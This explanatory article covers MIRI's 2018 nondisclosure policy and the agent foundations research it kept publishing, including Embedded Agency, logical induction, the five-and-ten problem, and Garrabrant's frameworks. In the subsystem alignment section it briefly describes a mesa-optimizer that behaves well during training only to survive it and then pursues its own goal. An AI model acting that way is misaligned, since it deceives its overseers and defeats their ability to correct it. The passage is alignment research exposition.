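# MIRI's public agent foundations research under its 2018 nondisclosure policy

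## What did MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy say, and which research did it cover?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. For most of its history it worked on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their builders intend. Its main concern was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across as many subjects as a person can, might cause a catastrophe. In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research results would stay internal unless it decided to release them. It kept publishing some of its mathematical work on how agents reason and decide, but described a newer set of projects only in outline. Research remained its main activity until 2024, when MIRI made public communication and policy change its top priority.

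MIRI was small but growing quickly in 2018. When it opened its yearly fundraiser on 26 November, MIRI (2018) estimated its spending for the year at about $3.5 million, up from $2.1 million in 2017, and forecast $4.8 million for 2019. It ultimately spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, including about $300,000 for a bigger office, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). Donors gave just over $5.1 million that year. MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019, and it hired three in 2018.

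### Agent foundations and deconfusion

MIRI's older research program, agent foundations, takes its name from a 2014 agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It is mathematical research on what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, covers the problems that arise when the agent is part of that world.

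MIRI aimed to clear up confusion around ideas such as "alignment" and "AGI", so that whoever builds AGI can see the problem clearly, rather than to produce a blueprint for a safe AI. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018), the post that announced the nondisclosure policy, explains this aim at length. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed the post, though several staff members wrote it together. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations team, wrote in a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the "Embedded Agency" series, that agent foundations is to other alignment research roughly what science is to engineering. His team was building understanding in the hope that the problem would come to look easier, while other researchers drew up plans for safe AI, looked for the flaws and tried to fix them.

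Soares calls what this research produces "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of a ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, tries subtracting infinity from both sides, and gets confused. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused about infinity. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, developed coherent concepts that a twenty-year-old student can now learn without being as clever as Cantor.

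Soares thought everyone, including himself, was still confused about alignment. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Nobody fears that AlphaGo will take over the world, partly because it reasons about a Go board and not about the world. Yet a hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the world, even if those beliefs are wrong, while a program with a perfect model of a chessboard is not. Soares could not say precisely what the difference is, and he took that as a sign that nobody had yet stated the alignment problem precisely.

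Logical induction shows what MIRI counted as success. Garrabrant and four co-authors published the theory in 2016. It deals with mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that a certain far-off digit of pi is a 7. One in ten seems a sensible probability for that claim, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1. It requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what the reasoner already knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi.

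The 2016 theory replaces that requirement with a market. Each mathematical statement becomes a share that pays one dollar if the statement turns out true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a slow search for proofs settles more and more statements. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run in a reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. If the prices kept giving far-off digits of pi a one-in-five chance of being 7, a simple strategy could make unlimited profits by selling those shares. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to settle near one in ten, long before anybody computes the digits. A known algorithm produces such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use.

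That slowness did not trouble Soares. He was excited that people could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier, more than by any particular theorem or algorithm. He acknowledged that machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, but said it was never meant for them.

MIRI withheld even results that practitioners could not use, partly because of capabilities spillover, the risk that an idea found for safety's sake also helps others build more powerful AI. Soares explained this risk with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of one rounded number, which shows how large the error can be but does nothing to make computers faster. If alignment theory turned out like that, MIRI would do best to spread it as widely as possible. Probability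 theory cannot sort pictures of cats on its own, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares found it plausible that a successful theory of alignment would resemble probability theory in this respect, and he thought it very hard to tell beforehand. His other reasons for the policy concerned speed and researchers' freedom to think. He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get outside feedback and raise funds.

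### The two streams of research in 2018

MIRI's agent foundations research continued in 2018, and Soares called it "a major focus". MIRI also pursued what it called its new research directions, which grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of this work about three years earlier.

The most ambitious of the new directions concerned optimization, the search for whatever scores best on some measure. Modern AI relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network in small steps to improve its score. This works on almost anything, but the resulting system is hard to understand. MIRI was looking for new low-level foundations for optimization that would apply as broadly and be transparent from the start. It was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that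 its algorithms would not be able to distinguish cats from other animals any time soon. MIRI also hoped to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition", without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. It was also running experiments on alignment problems that it considered deeper than any yet put into a computer environment.

The new research all involved writing software to test intuitions. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and its researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory, a formal system that sorts expressions into types and rules out meaningless combinations. The new work also changed MIRI's hiring, because good engineers from many backgrounds could speed it up, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual sort of mathematician.

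The two streams had similar purposes. Soares described the new directions as an attack on the same sort of problem from new angles, and he told readers who weren't excited about logical inductors that the new work probably wouldn't excite them either. While working mostly on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem from the 2014 agenda. The problem is to determine when an agent that can modify itself or build successors will preserve chosen properties, such as safety. He said that a paper would follow but gave no date.

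MIRI disclosed very little beyond these themes. Its announcement did not identify the alignment problems it was experimenting on or describe any of the algorithms, and Soares wrote that the technical details would not go out "anytime soon". The closest he came to a concrete research question was asking whether there is a loophole-free way to cap the amount of optimization happening inside an optimizer.

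MIRI's hiring and accounts are also poor guides to its private research. On 28 November, MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, but his own project, a language for writing complex programs with known properties, was independent of the new directions. MIRI divided its 2018 spending into personnel, program activities and the cost of doing business, not by stream of research. It called its progress on the new directions "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked, a claim readers could not check. Two years after the announcement, MIRI (2020) reported that these directions had "largely failed".

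### The wording and its scope

MIRI called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares wrote that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to publish them, usually based on "a specific anticipated safety upside from their release".

Soares said the policy covered "most" results and "most" of the research as a whole, but he did not say which part was exempt. The policy was therefore a default rather than a ban. MIRI was still publishing agent foundations work the following spring, so "radio silent" was an overstatement in the news site Axios's headline, *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. The policy did break with tradition, since computer scientists routinely post their papers for anyone to read.

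It is harder to tell whether the policy covered agent foundations, because MIRI described its scope in two ways. MIRI's fundraiser post, four days after the announcement, linked the policy to "this research" in a sentence about the new directions, which suggests that it did not cover agent foundations. Six months later, MIRI wrote of a policy for "our research overall". The broader description fits the original wording better, since "results discovered within MIRI" makes no exception for either stream. It also fits a case from 2019. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote that he and MIRI had discussed the policy and agreed to treat his research agenda as "a reasonable exception", which he would probably not have needed if the policy covered only the Haskell projects.

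So most likely the nondisclosure default applied to everyone, and MIRI withheld almost all the technical content of the new directions but released agent foundations work more freely. How much agent foundations work it held back is unknown. MIRI said that a larger share of its 2018 research was non-public than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts for the year, but that remark covers the whole organization.

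### When the policy began

"Embedded Agency", the best-known piece of MIRI's public research, came out before MIRI announced the nondisclosure policy. The first post dates from 29 October 2018, judging by the web address that BlueDot Impact, an AI safety course provider, lists for the original in its audio version. The series helped launch the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. Shah (2018) reported in *Alignment Newsletter #31* on 5 November that the forum was publishing a daily post from one of three new series, among them the one on embedded agency. The last post followed on 8 November, two weeks before MIRI announced the policy on 22 November. MIRI advertised both the series and the policy in its *November 2018 newsletter* (2018) on 26 November.

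"Embedded Agency" is therefore weak evidence of how MIRI chose what to release once the rule was public. The later versions are slightly better evidence. Demski and Garrabrant issued a lightly rewritten paper in February 2019 and substantially updated every version in August 2020, so MIRI was content to keep developing this material publicly.

MIRI was keeping some research private before it announced the policy, and it seems to have adopted the practice gradually. In April 2017, MIRI told supporters in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that work on some exploratory new directions would be "non-public-facing at least through late 2017", and that it would reconsider in the fall whether to make projects public-facing. The outcome of that review is not on record. When MIRI (2017) opened its fundraiser in December, it described the new directions but mentioned no general rule on disclosure.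 MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), published in March 2018, gave Garrabrant's forecasts of progress in each research area, which left out any research that MIRI did not expect to make public in the near future. MIRI plainly had a category of private research by then, but the plans do not present privacy as the default.

The most direct statement is in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), published six days after the announcement, which says that MIRI had been "increasingly adopting" a policy of not disclosing many of its results since early 2017. Soares wrote in November 2018 that MIRI had "recently decided" on the rule. The two accounts are consistent if the practice began with the exploratory projects in 2017, spread over the next year and a half, and then became the general default. None of these posts gives the month when it became the default.

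MIRI had withheld research before the 2018 policy. The April 2017 post mentions earlier non-public research, and Soares's announcement quotes a board member, Anna Salamon, recalling how anxiously MIRI had checked that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it. One outside reviewer of AI safety charities knew of a case in 2010, when MIRI decided not to publish something for similar reasons and, as far as the reviewer knew, never released it.

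## What agent foundations work did MIRI publish?

"Embedded Agency", which Demski and Garrabrant call an "informal survey" of obstacles, is mostly a list of open problems. It contains few solutions, and most of those are partial and older than the survey. Between 2018 and 2021, MIRI researchers also published short posts on decision theory, a paper on machine learning systems that acquire goals of their own, some work on learning theory, and two mathematical frameworks by Garrabrant.

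### A player and a robot

Demski and Garrabrant begin with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can model the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is outside the game.

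"Embedded Agency" (2018) describes Emmy, a fictional robot who lives in the world she is trying to change. Unlike someone playing a video game, she has no controller or screen separating her from that world. Her mind is smaller than the world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She can alter herself, for better or worse, and her parts might come to work against each other.

Standard theory describes Alexei. Its purest example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, weights a program of length ℓ by 2^−ℓ so that simpler environments count for more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy as well as they understand AIXI.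 They divide that task into four areas, which they warn are closely connected.

### Decision theory

In standard decision theory, an agent has a function from actions to outcomes and picks the action with the best outcome. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about the world and she will take only one action. If she knows herself well enough to predict that action, she has trouble working out what would happen if she took a different one. She can't use ordinary conditional probability for this, because the probability of outcome B given action A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which is 0/0 when she is certain that she won't do A.

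This can go badly wrong in the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant model this as two short programs that can refer to each other's source code. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

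With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 pays more. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □ meaning "is provable", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. The argument below takes P to be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

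1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so x is greater than y and the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this too, since it has the code of both programs.
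6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, because P is true. But the second half of P is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and it never takes the $10 because it has proved P. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". More learning or thinking does not correct the error.

They admit that the example is a slight cheat, because the agent takes the $5 when its search succeeds and the $10 by default. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and takes the better action. It gets the $10 in this simple universe, but the spurious proof can be the shortest one in a universe that behaves the same way and is harder to predict.

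Demski and Garrabrant argue that the uncertainty real agents have about their own behavior doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. An uncertain agent can also imagine unreasonable consequences for actions it rarely takes. For example, an agent that nearly always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and conclude that turning right would be a disaster.

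Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random works better, because it learns from experience. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it applies to be a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. It might get away with a rare random theft, but it wouldn't be hired if its policy were to steal.

An agent faces further problems when other minds can predict it. In one example, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 on each high card, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob can only guess one half, and she loses 25 cents every game. She would do best to commit beforehand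 to never showing her card, even though she will regret it whenever she draws a low one.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gets this right by having an agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. But it works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

### Embedded world-models

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and adjusts the probability of each as evidence comes in. Most theorems showing that such reasoners perform well assume that the true world is on the list, which is called realizability. Emmy can't straightforwardly meet this assumption, because a complete description of her world would include a complete description of her.

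Without realizability, a Bayesian is still guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best hypothesis she considers. But her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and she may get causes wrong. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good action, and the known results on how well AIXI acts all assume realizability.

Being part of the world also creates paradoxes for an agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road before it is built, when the builders will look at the map and deliberately choose a different route. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015, avoid such contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. They let agents reason about one another without getting stuck in an endless loop, but they require unlimited computing power.

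An agent with limited computing power can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs. This affects more than mathematics, because an agent that can't tell what a hypothesis predicts doesn't know how much credit the hypothesis deserves when a prediction comes true. Logical induction offers a partial answer. Demski and Garrabrant offer less on how an agent should switch between detailed and rough models of the same world, or what it should do when it finds that its best model doesn't include the things it values.

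### Robust delegation

Bayesian updating also keeps an agent consistent over time, so that its actions don't undercut each other. Emmy can't rely on that, because she may rebuild herself or create a successor much smarter than she is. She has to trust this successor even though she can't predict what it will do. Humans building advanced AI face the same problem.

Löb's theorem also implies that an agent becomes inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts the results of its own reasoning. If it instead trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever, since it can always do the task later. The tiling results that Demski and Garrabrant cite avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for "good enough".

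The successor also needs the right goal. Goodhart's law, named after an economist, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they start optimizing for it. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens:

- **Regressional:** the measure is only loosely related to the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height will find them less good than their height suggested.
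- **Extremal:** hard optimization leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship breaks down.
- **Causal:** the measure doesn't cause the goal. Carrying an umbrella won't make it rain.
- **Adversarial:** another agent manipulates the measure.

Taylor's "quantilizer" is a partial defense against the extremal kind. It takes a trusted range of actions, keeps the fraction f that score best, and chooses among those at random. If the scores across the trusted range are wrong by at most c on average, the quantilizer overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 0.1 points and a cutoff at the top 1%, the limit is 10 points. A stricter cutoff seems to improve performance but raises the risk, and nobody knows where the trusted range would come from. Also, nothing in particular makes a quantilizer remain one when it improves itself.

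### Subsystem alignment

Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, with a single goal, but Emmy has to split large problems into smaller ones. If she is building a house, a part of her that cares only about building stairs may spoil the house.

She may also create such a part by accident. Machine learning searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, and that program may itself carry out a search. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the "base optimizer" and the optimizer it finds a "mesa-optimizer". Their example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. A clever enough mesa-optimizer might behave well during training only to survive it, then pursue its own goal afterwards.

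Testing can't rule this out in general. Suppose a program must never print 0, and researchers can only watch it print 1s. To be certain about the program, they would have to watch it for longer than any program of the same length could take to print its first 0. That time grows faster than any computable function of the length. Favoring short or fast programs doesn't solve the problem, because a slightly longer program can delay its 0 enormously.

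### How the survey developed

The problems predated 2018. In a comment on the opening post, Garrabrant called the series "basically a refactoring" of the older agent foundations agenda, with one central puzzle in place of a list of separate ones. MIRI had also used the same categories in its research plans in March 2018, though it called world-models "naturalized" then and changed the word to "embedded" in November.

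The posts of late 2018 became a paper in February 2019, and MIRI's *Revisions* lists two later versions, dated 25 August and 6 October 2020. In *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, Demski explained the August revision by saying that the old text often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain".

Most of the new material in the revision made the problems clearer. The revision expanded the discussions of random exploration and games with predictors from a few sentences each to full sections, explained quantilizers in much more detail, and added the argument about programs that print 0. It also withdrew a claim that Bayesian estimates were "the end of the story" for the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because such estimates are often too hard to compute and again assume realizability.

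Demski and Garrabrant deliberately left open how much AI developers need this research. They did not expect a future AI to fail because it was "bad at counterfactuals", but they thought ordinary research on making AI more capable was unlikely to clear up the underlying confusion.

### What followed, from 2018 to 2020

Alongside the finished series, MIRI (2018) advertised several short posts, mostly on decision theory. One was titled "A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT". Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by what it would be evidence of. Garrabrant also released a set of exercises on fixed-point theorems, which show when a function must leave some input unchanged and are useful for reasoning about self-reference.

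In its fundraiser that month, MIRI (2018) described its recent public results in agent foundations as "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. One was Soares's paper on tiling agents. The other, "The Inner Alignment Problem", came out in June 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Garrabrant wrote it with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, some of whom were outside MIRI. The paper covers mesa-optimizers in detail and is more directly about machine learning than most of MIRI's theory. In their 2020 revision, Demski and Garrabrant adopted its vocabulary in place of their earlier term, "optimization daemons".

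Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, approached some of the same problems through learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can guarantee. MIRI announced her paper on "delegative reinforcement learning" shortly before a 2019 workshop. In it, a learner avoids traps, meaning mistakes it can't undo, by occasionally handing a decision to an adviser. A 2017 paper of hers deals with forecasting from incomplete models, which describe only some features of the world. This is relevant to realizability because an agent too small to hold a true model of the whole world might still hold a true partial one.

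Demski also wrote about realizability. His essay "Radical Probabilism", included in MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020), is an overview of good reasoning without Bayesian updating. He wants a reasoner's beliefs to settle down eventually, even when the truth was never among its hypotheses.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's two frameworks come closer to new theory than anything in the survey. He introduced the first, Cartesian frames, in a series of forum posts in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of it to philosophers. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each state the environment could be in, and an outcome in each cell. Formally, it consists of a set of acts A, a set of environments E, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and an environment.

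Their example is a driver choosing a road, with numbers for how much she likes each result:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before she discovers the country road, her frame has only the top two rows. A "morphism" links this smaller frame to the larger one by mapping her acts from the smaller to the larger and the weather from the larger to the smaller, so that corresponding pairs of act and weather give the same outcome. For example, taking the seaside road in the rain is worth 1 in both frames.

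"Cartesian Frames" uses such links to define when one agent is part of another. A sales department is a subagent of its company, and someone who has committed to a plan is a subagent of the freer person she was before. Each frame still has a sharp line between agent and environment, as Alexei's game does, but Garrabrant added a way to compare different places to draw it.

### Finite factored sets

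The second framework concerns time. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to infer which events cause which from statistics alone, given a list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that choosing those variables is already a large part of the task. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for instance, is reasoning with the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted a method that starts with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

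He treats a variable as a partition, a division of the outcomes into groups. A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that any choice of one group from each partition has exactly one outcome in common. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. The trivial one is a single partition that puts each number in its own group. The other three have the form 2 × 2. Four numbers can be split into two pairs in three ways, 01|23, 02|13 and 03|12, and any two of these splits make a factorization because a group from one and a group from the other always share exactly one number. For example, 01 and 13 share only the number 1. All three splits together do not make a factorization, since they allow eight combinations of groups and there are only four numbers.

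The numbers can be read as the results of two coin flips, written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The split 01|23 corresponds to the first coin, 02|13 to the second, and 03|12 to whether the two match. Garrabrant defines a variable's history as the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable comes before another if the first's history is contained in the second's. If the two coins are the factors, each coin comes before the variable for whether they match.

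Data can count against a factorization, because its factors have to be statistically independent. If both coins are biased but independent, "first coin" and "match" are not independent, so they cannot be the factors. Two variables are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factor. Garrabrant extends this definition to cases where some facts are already known. His main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal given those facts exactly when they are independent given those facts under every probability distribution on the factored set.

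A six-element set has 61 factorizations, and a twelve-element set has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the standard online encyclopedia of number sequences didn't include these numbers, and he added them in April 2021. His key results cover only finite sets, and he mostly left the application to embedded agency for future work.

### The missing tiling paper

These two papers, both from September 2021, are the last agent foundations papers on MIRI's publications list. The list has nothing from 2022 or 2023, and its later entries, which run to late 2025, all concern AI policy and evaluation.

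Soares's tiling paper isn't on the list either. His only listed paper with tiling in its title is "Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs", from 2014. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's later call for help, reviews the history of tiling research and mentions many unpublished results, but not Soares's solution. So the paper most likely never came out, and outsiders have had no proof to check. Soares may simply not have finished it. In 2018 he promised it "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

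## How did MIRI decide what to release?

MIRI's rule called for an explicit decision before each release, but Soares did not say who would make that decision, how they would weigh the expected safety benefit against the risk, or how long they should take. He set MIRI's overall strategy, but the evidence from 2019 suggests that researchers mostly judged their own work.

Soares wanted to convey what he believed about the policy, not to give an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to adopt it.

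### Speed and freedom to think

Soares was in a hurry because he didn't know how long humanity had to prepare for AGI. He wanted MIRI to concentrate on research and leave outreach to others, who he thought were already doing plenty. Explaining unfinished ideas took time away from having new ones. Academic papers were also a poor fit for MIRI's work, because he knew of no AI journal or conference where researchers could simply report that they used to be confused about something and were now a little less confused.

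Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much, because he thought MIRI's current research was, at best, like the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism. Faraday recorded his discoveries in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines of mathematics. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for Maxwell. Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it did the research, and he concluded that they gained little from his explanations. He expected the ideas to become much easier to explain once they were more developed.

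Soares's most unusual reason for the policy was that privacy could help researchers think. He said that many MIRI researchers, including himself, flinched away from new ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas could help someone build more powerful AI. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing said there would be shared elsewhere, except perhaps after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there.

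This is thin evidence, because Soares gave no numbers and a retreat differs from an ordinary working day in many other ways. But David Manheim, replying to the announcement, described a similar problem in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent certain threats in case they give somebody ideas.

Researchers had previously considered whether an idea was safe to share before telling their colleagues about it. The policy also let them tell colleagues first and consider safety only if MIRI wanted to publish the idea, which saved effort even when the concern turned out to be unfounded. This benefit depended on colleagues sharing ideas freely, but Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, later described secrecy inside the organization as well.

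### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares's case for caution about capabilities spillover depends on comparing interval arithmetic, which was safe to share, with probability theory, which later contributed to machine learning. An interval version of the square root function takes an input between 4 and 9 and returns an output between 2 and 3. Handling the rounding errors correctly takes careful thought, but interval arithmetic can't speed up matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

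Probability theory is harder to judge because its influence was indirect. Engineers can build a program that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability, so a list of the theory's direct uses would have made it look harmless. Soares favored caution and "potentially very long delays" because the consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear.

This fear matters most if AGI is far off. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, MIRI's ideas would have had little time to influence how others built it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and Soares didn't want to commit to a plan that was safe only if it arrived soon. But his argument from haste is strongest if AGI is near. So he had some reason for the policy in either case, although a long delay would be especially harmful if AGI was near, because other safety researchers would have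 less time to use MIRI's findings.

### Why release anything?

If MIRI followed the spillover argument to its limit, it would publish nothing. If nobody can tell in advance whether an insight resembles interval arithmetic or probability theory, then reviewing it before release can't show that it is harmless. According to one supporter, MIRI spent almost six months checking logical induction, but it could learn little from that about what the idea might lead to in ten years.

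Soares's rule partly avoids this problem because it requires an expected benefit rather than proof that a result is safe, and a large enough benefit can justify an unknown risk. However, Soares also thought that MIRI's findings were not yet much use to anyone else. If the risk is unclear and the benefit is small, the rule favors releasing very little.

Repeating what is already public adds little risk, and MIRI had been publishing on most of the problems in "Embedded Agency" since 2014. An open problem also seems to reveal less than a solution. Someone who reads about the five-and-ten problem learns how an agent can go wrong, but not how to build a better one. But Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this distinction.

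Soares also wanted to keep the option of sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups, or with groups that took security seriously and were committed to the common good. He expected MIRI to make better decisions later, when it understood its results better. But he acknowledged that waiting leaves others less time to build on a finding and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it.

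### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares expected the drawbacks of the policy to be "substantial". With less research to share, MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with people before hiring them. It would get less feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved support. Keeping research private would also have social drawbacks and take some organizing. Researchers outside MIRI would make slower progress without its insights, though this didn't worry him much at the time. He planned to offset some of the damage to hiring and expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks "in full".

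These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 MIRI had more money and no longer saw outreach as its particular strength, so Soares thought it could accept the drawbacks.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), and readers there described further drawbacks of nondisclosure. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its existing work, and Hobson thought even rough notes would help, once MIRI was confident they were safe. Another reader, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. John Maxwell saw an argument for some duplication,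 because separate teams are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw.

MIRI kept growing despite the policy. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth due in February, against a goal of about ten. It expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, up from around $6 million in 2019. In November 2019, one MIRI researcher said he was somewhat surprised that more people hadn't stopped donating. This evidence doesn't show how much faster MIRI might have grown if it had published more, and the figures don't measure the loss of outside feedback.

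### Hubinger's exception

Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, is the clearest example of the rule in practice. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he wrote that his research would "remain public by default", with MIRI's agreement. He thought he needed to share research to work with both the AI safety and machine learning communities. He would still review his results for possible harm, but he would try to publish anything that didn't seem to pose a meaningful risk.

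This reversed the burden of proof. MIRI's general rule required a reason to publish, whereas Hubinger needed a reason not to.

Hubinger's research also doesn't fit a simple division between public mathematics and private software. He was working on inner alignment, the problem of mesa-optimizers with the wrong goals. He wanted to solve it for amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI system on answers that a person produces with help from copies of an earlier system. MIRI let him publish this work even though it was closer to mainstream machine learning than most of agent foundations. The decision depended more on Hubinger's reasons for openness, which MIRI was willing to accept, than on the subject.

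A commenter on Hubinger's post described a looser rule than the one MIRI announced. The commenter wrote that if everyone involved in a research program thinks it should obviously be public, then it should be, without "a bunch of bureaucracy". In the commenter's account, the policy was meant to help researchers and relieve them of pressure to decide too early, not to overrule their considered conclusions. The commenter was most likely Soares, because MIRI reported in its fundraiser shortly afterward that he had "recently expressed similar thoughts" about nondisclosure.

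The commenter's version drops the requirement for a specific safety benefit, and it is hard to reconcile with the spillover argument. If it is very hard to predict where an insight will lead, researchers should rarely find it obvious that their work is safe to publish. The commenter saw part of this problem and expected that, because machine learning rewards publication, many people would decide too quickly that their work was obviously safe. The commenter proposed making it socially comfortable to decide against publishing, which still leaves the decision with the researchers.

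In another account, a researcher whom MIRI funded, most likely Vanessa Kosoy, said that the policy had no direct effect on their work and that they had used their own judgment about what to publish both before and after MIRI adopted it. They published the vast majority of their research. They didn't pursue lines of work that they thought would increase risk, and what they kept private was mostly early ideas that they never developed.

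These accounts fit MIRI's 2019 description of itself as an organization with little hierarchy that prided itself on "minimizing bureaucracy". MIRI said its more mathematical research in particular followed each researcher's own views and tastes. The accounts are much less informative about the new research directions, which involved several people and for which Soares had already ruled out releasing technical details soon.

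### Why "Embedded Agency" was public

Soares gave no specific reason for releasing "Embedded Agency" when he announced the policy. MIRI may never have made a decision about it under the new rule, since the series was already out. Soares did use it to make MIRI's case, referring readers to it for an explanation of why existing concepts were too imprecise to describe an aligned AI.

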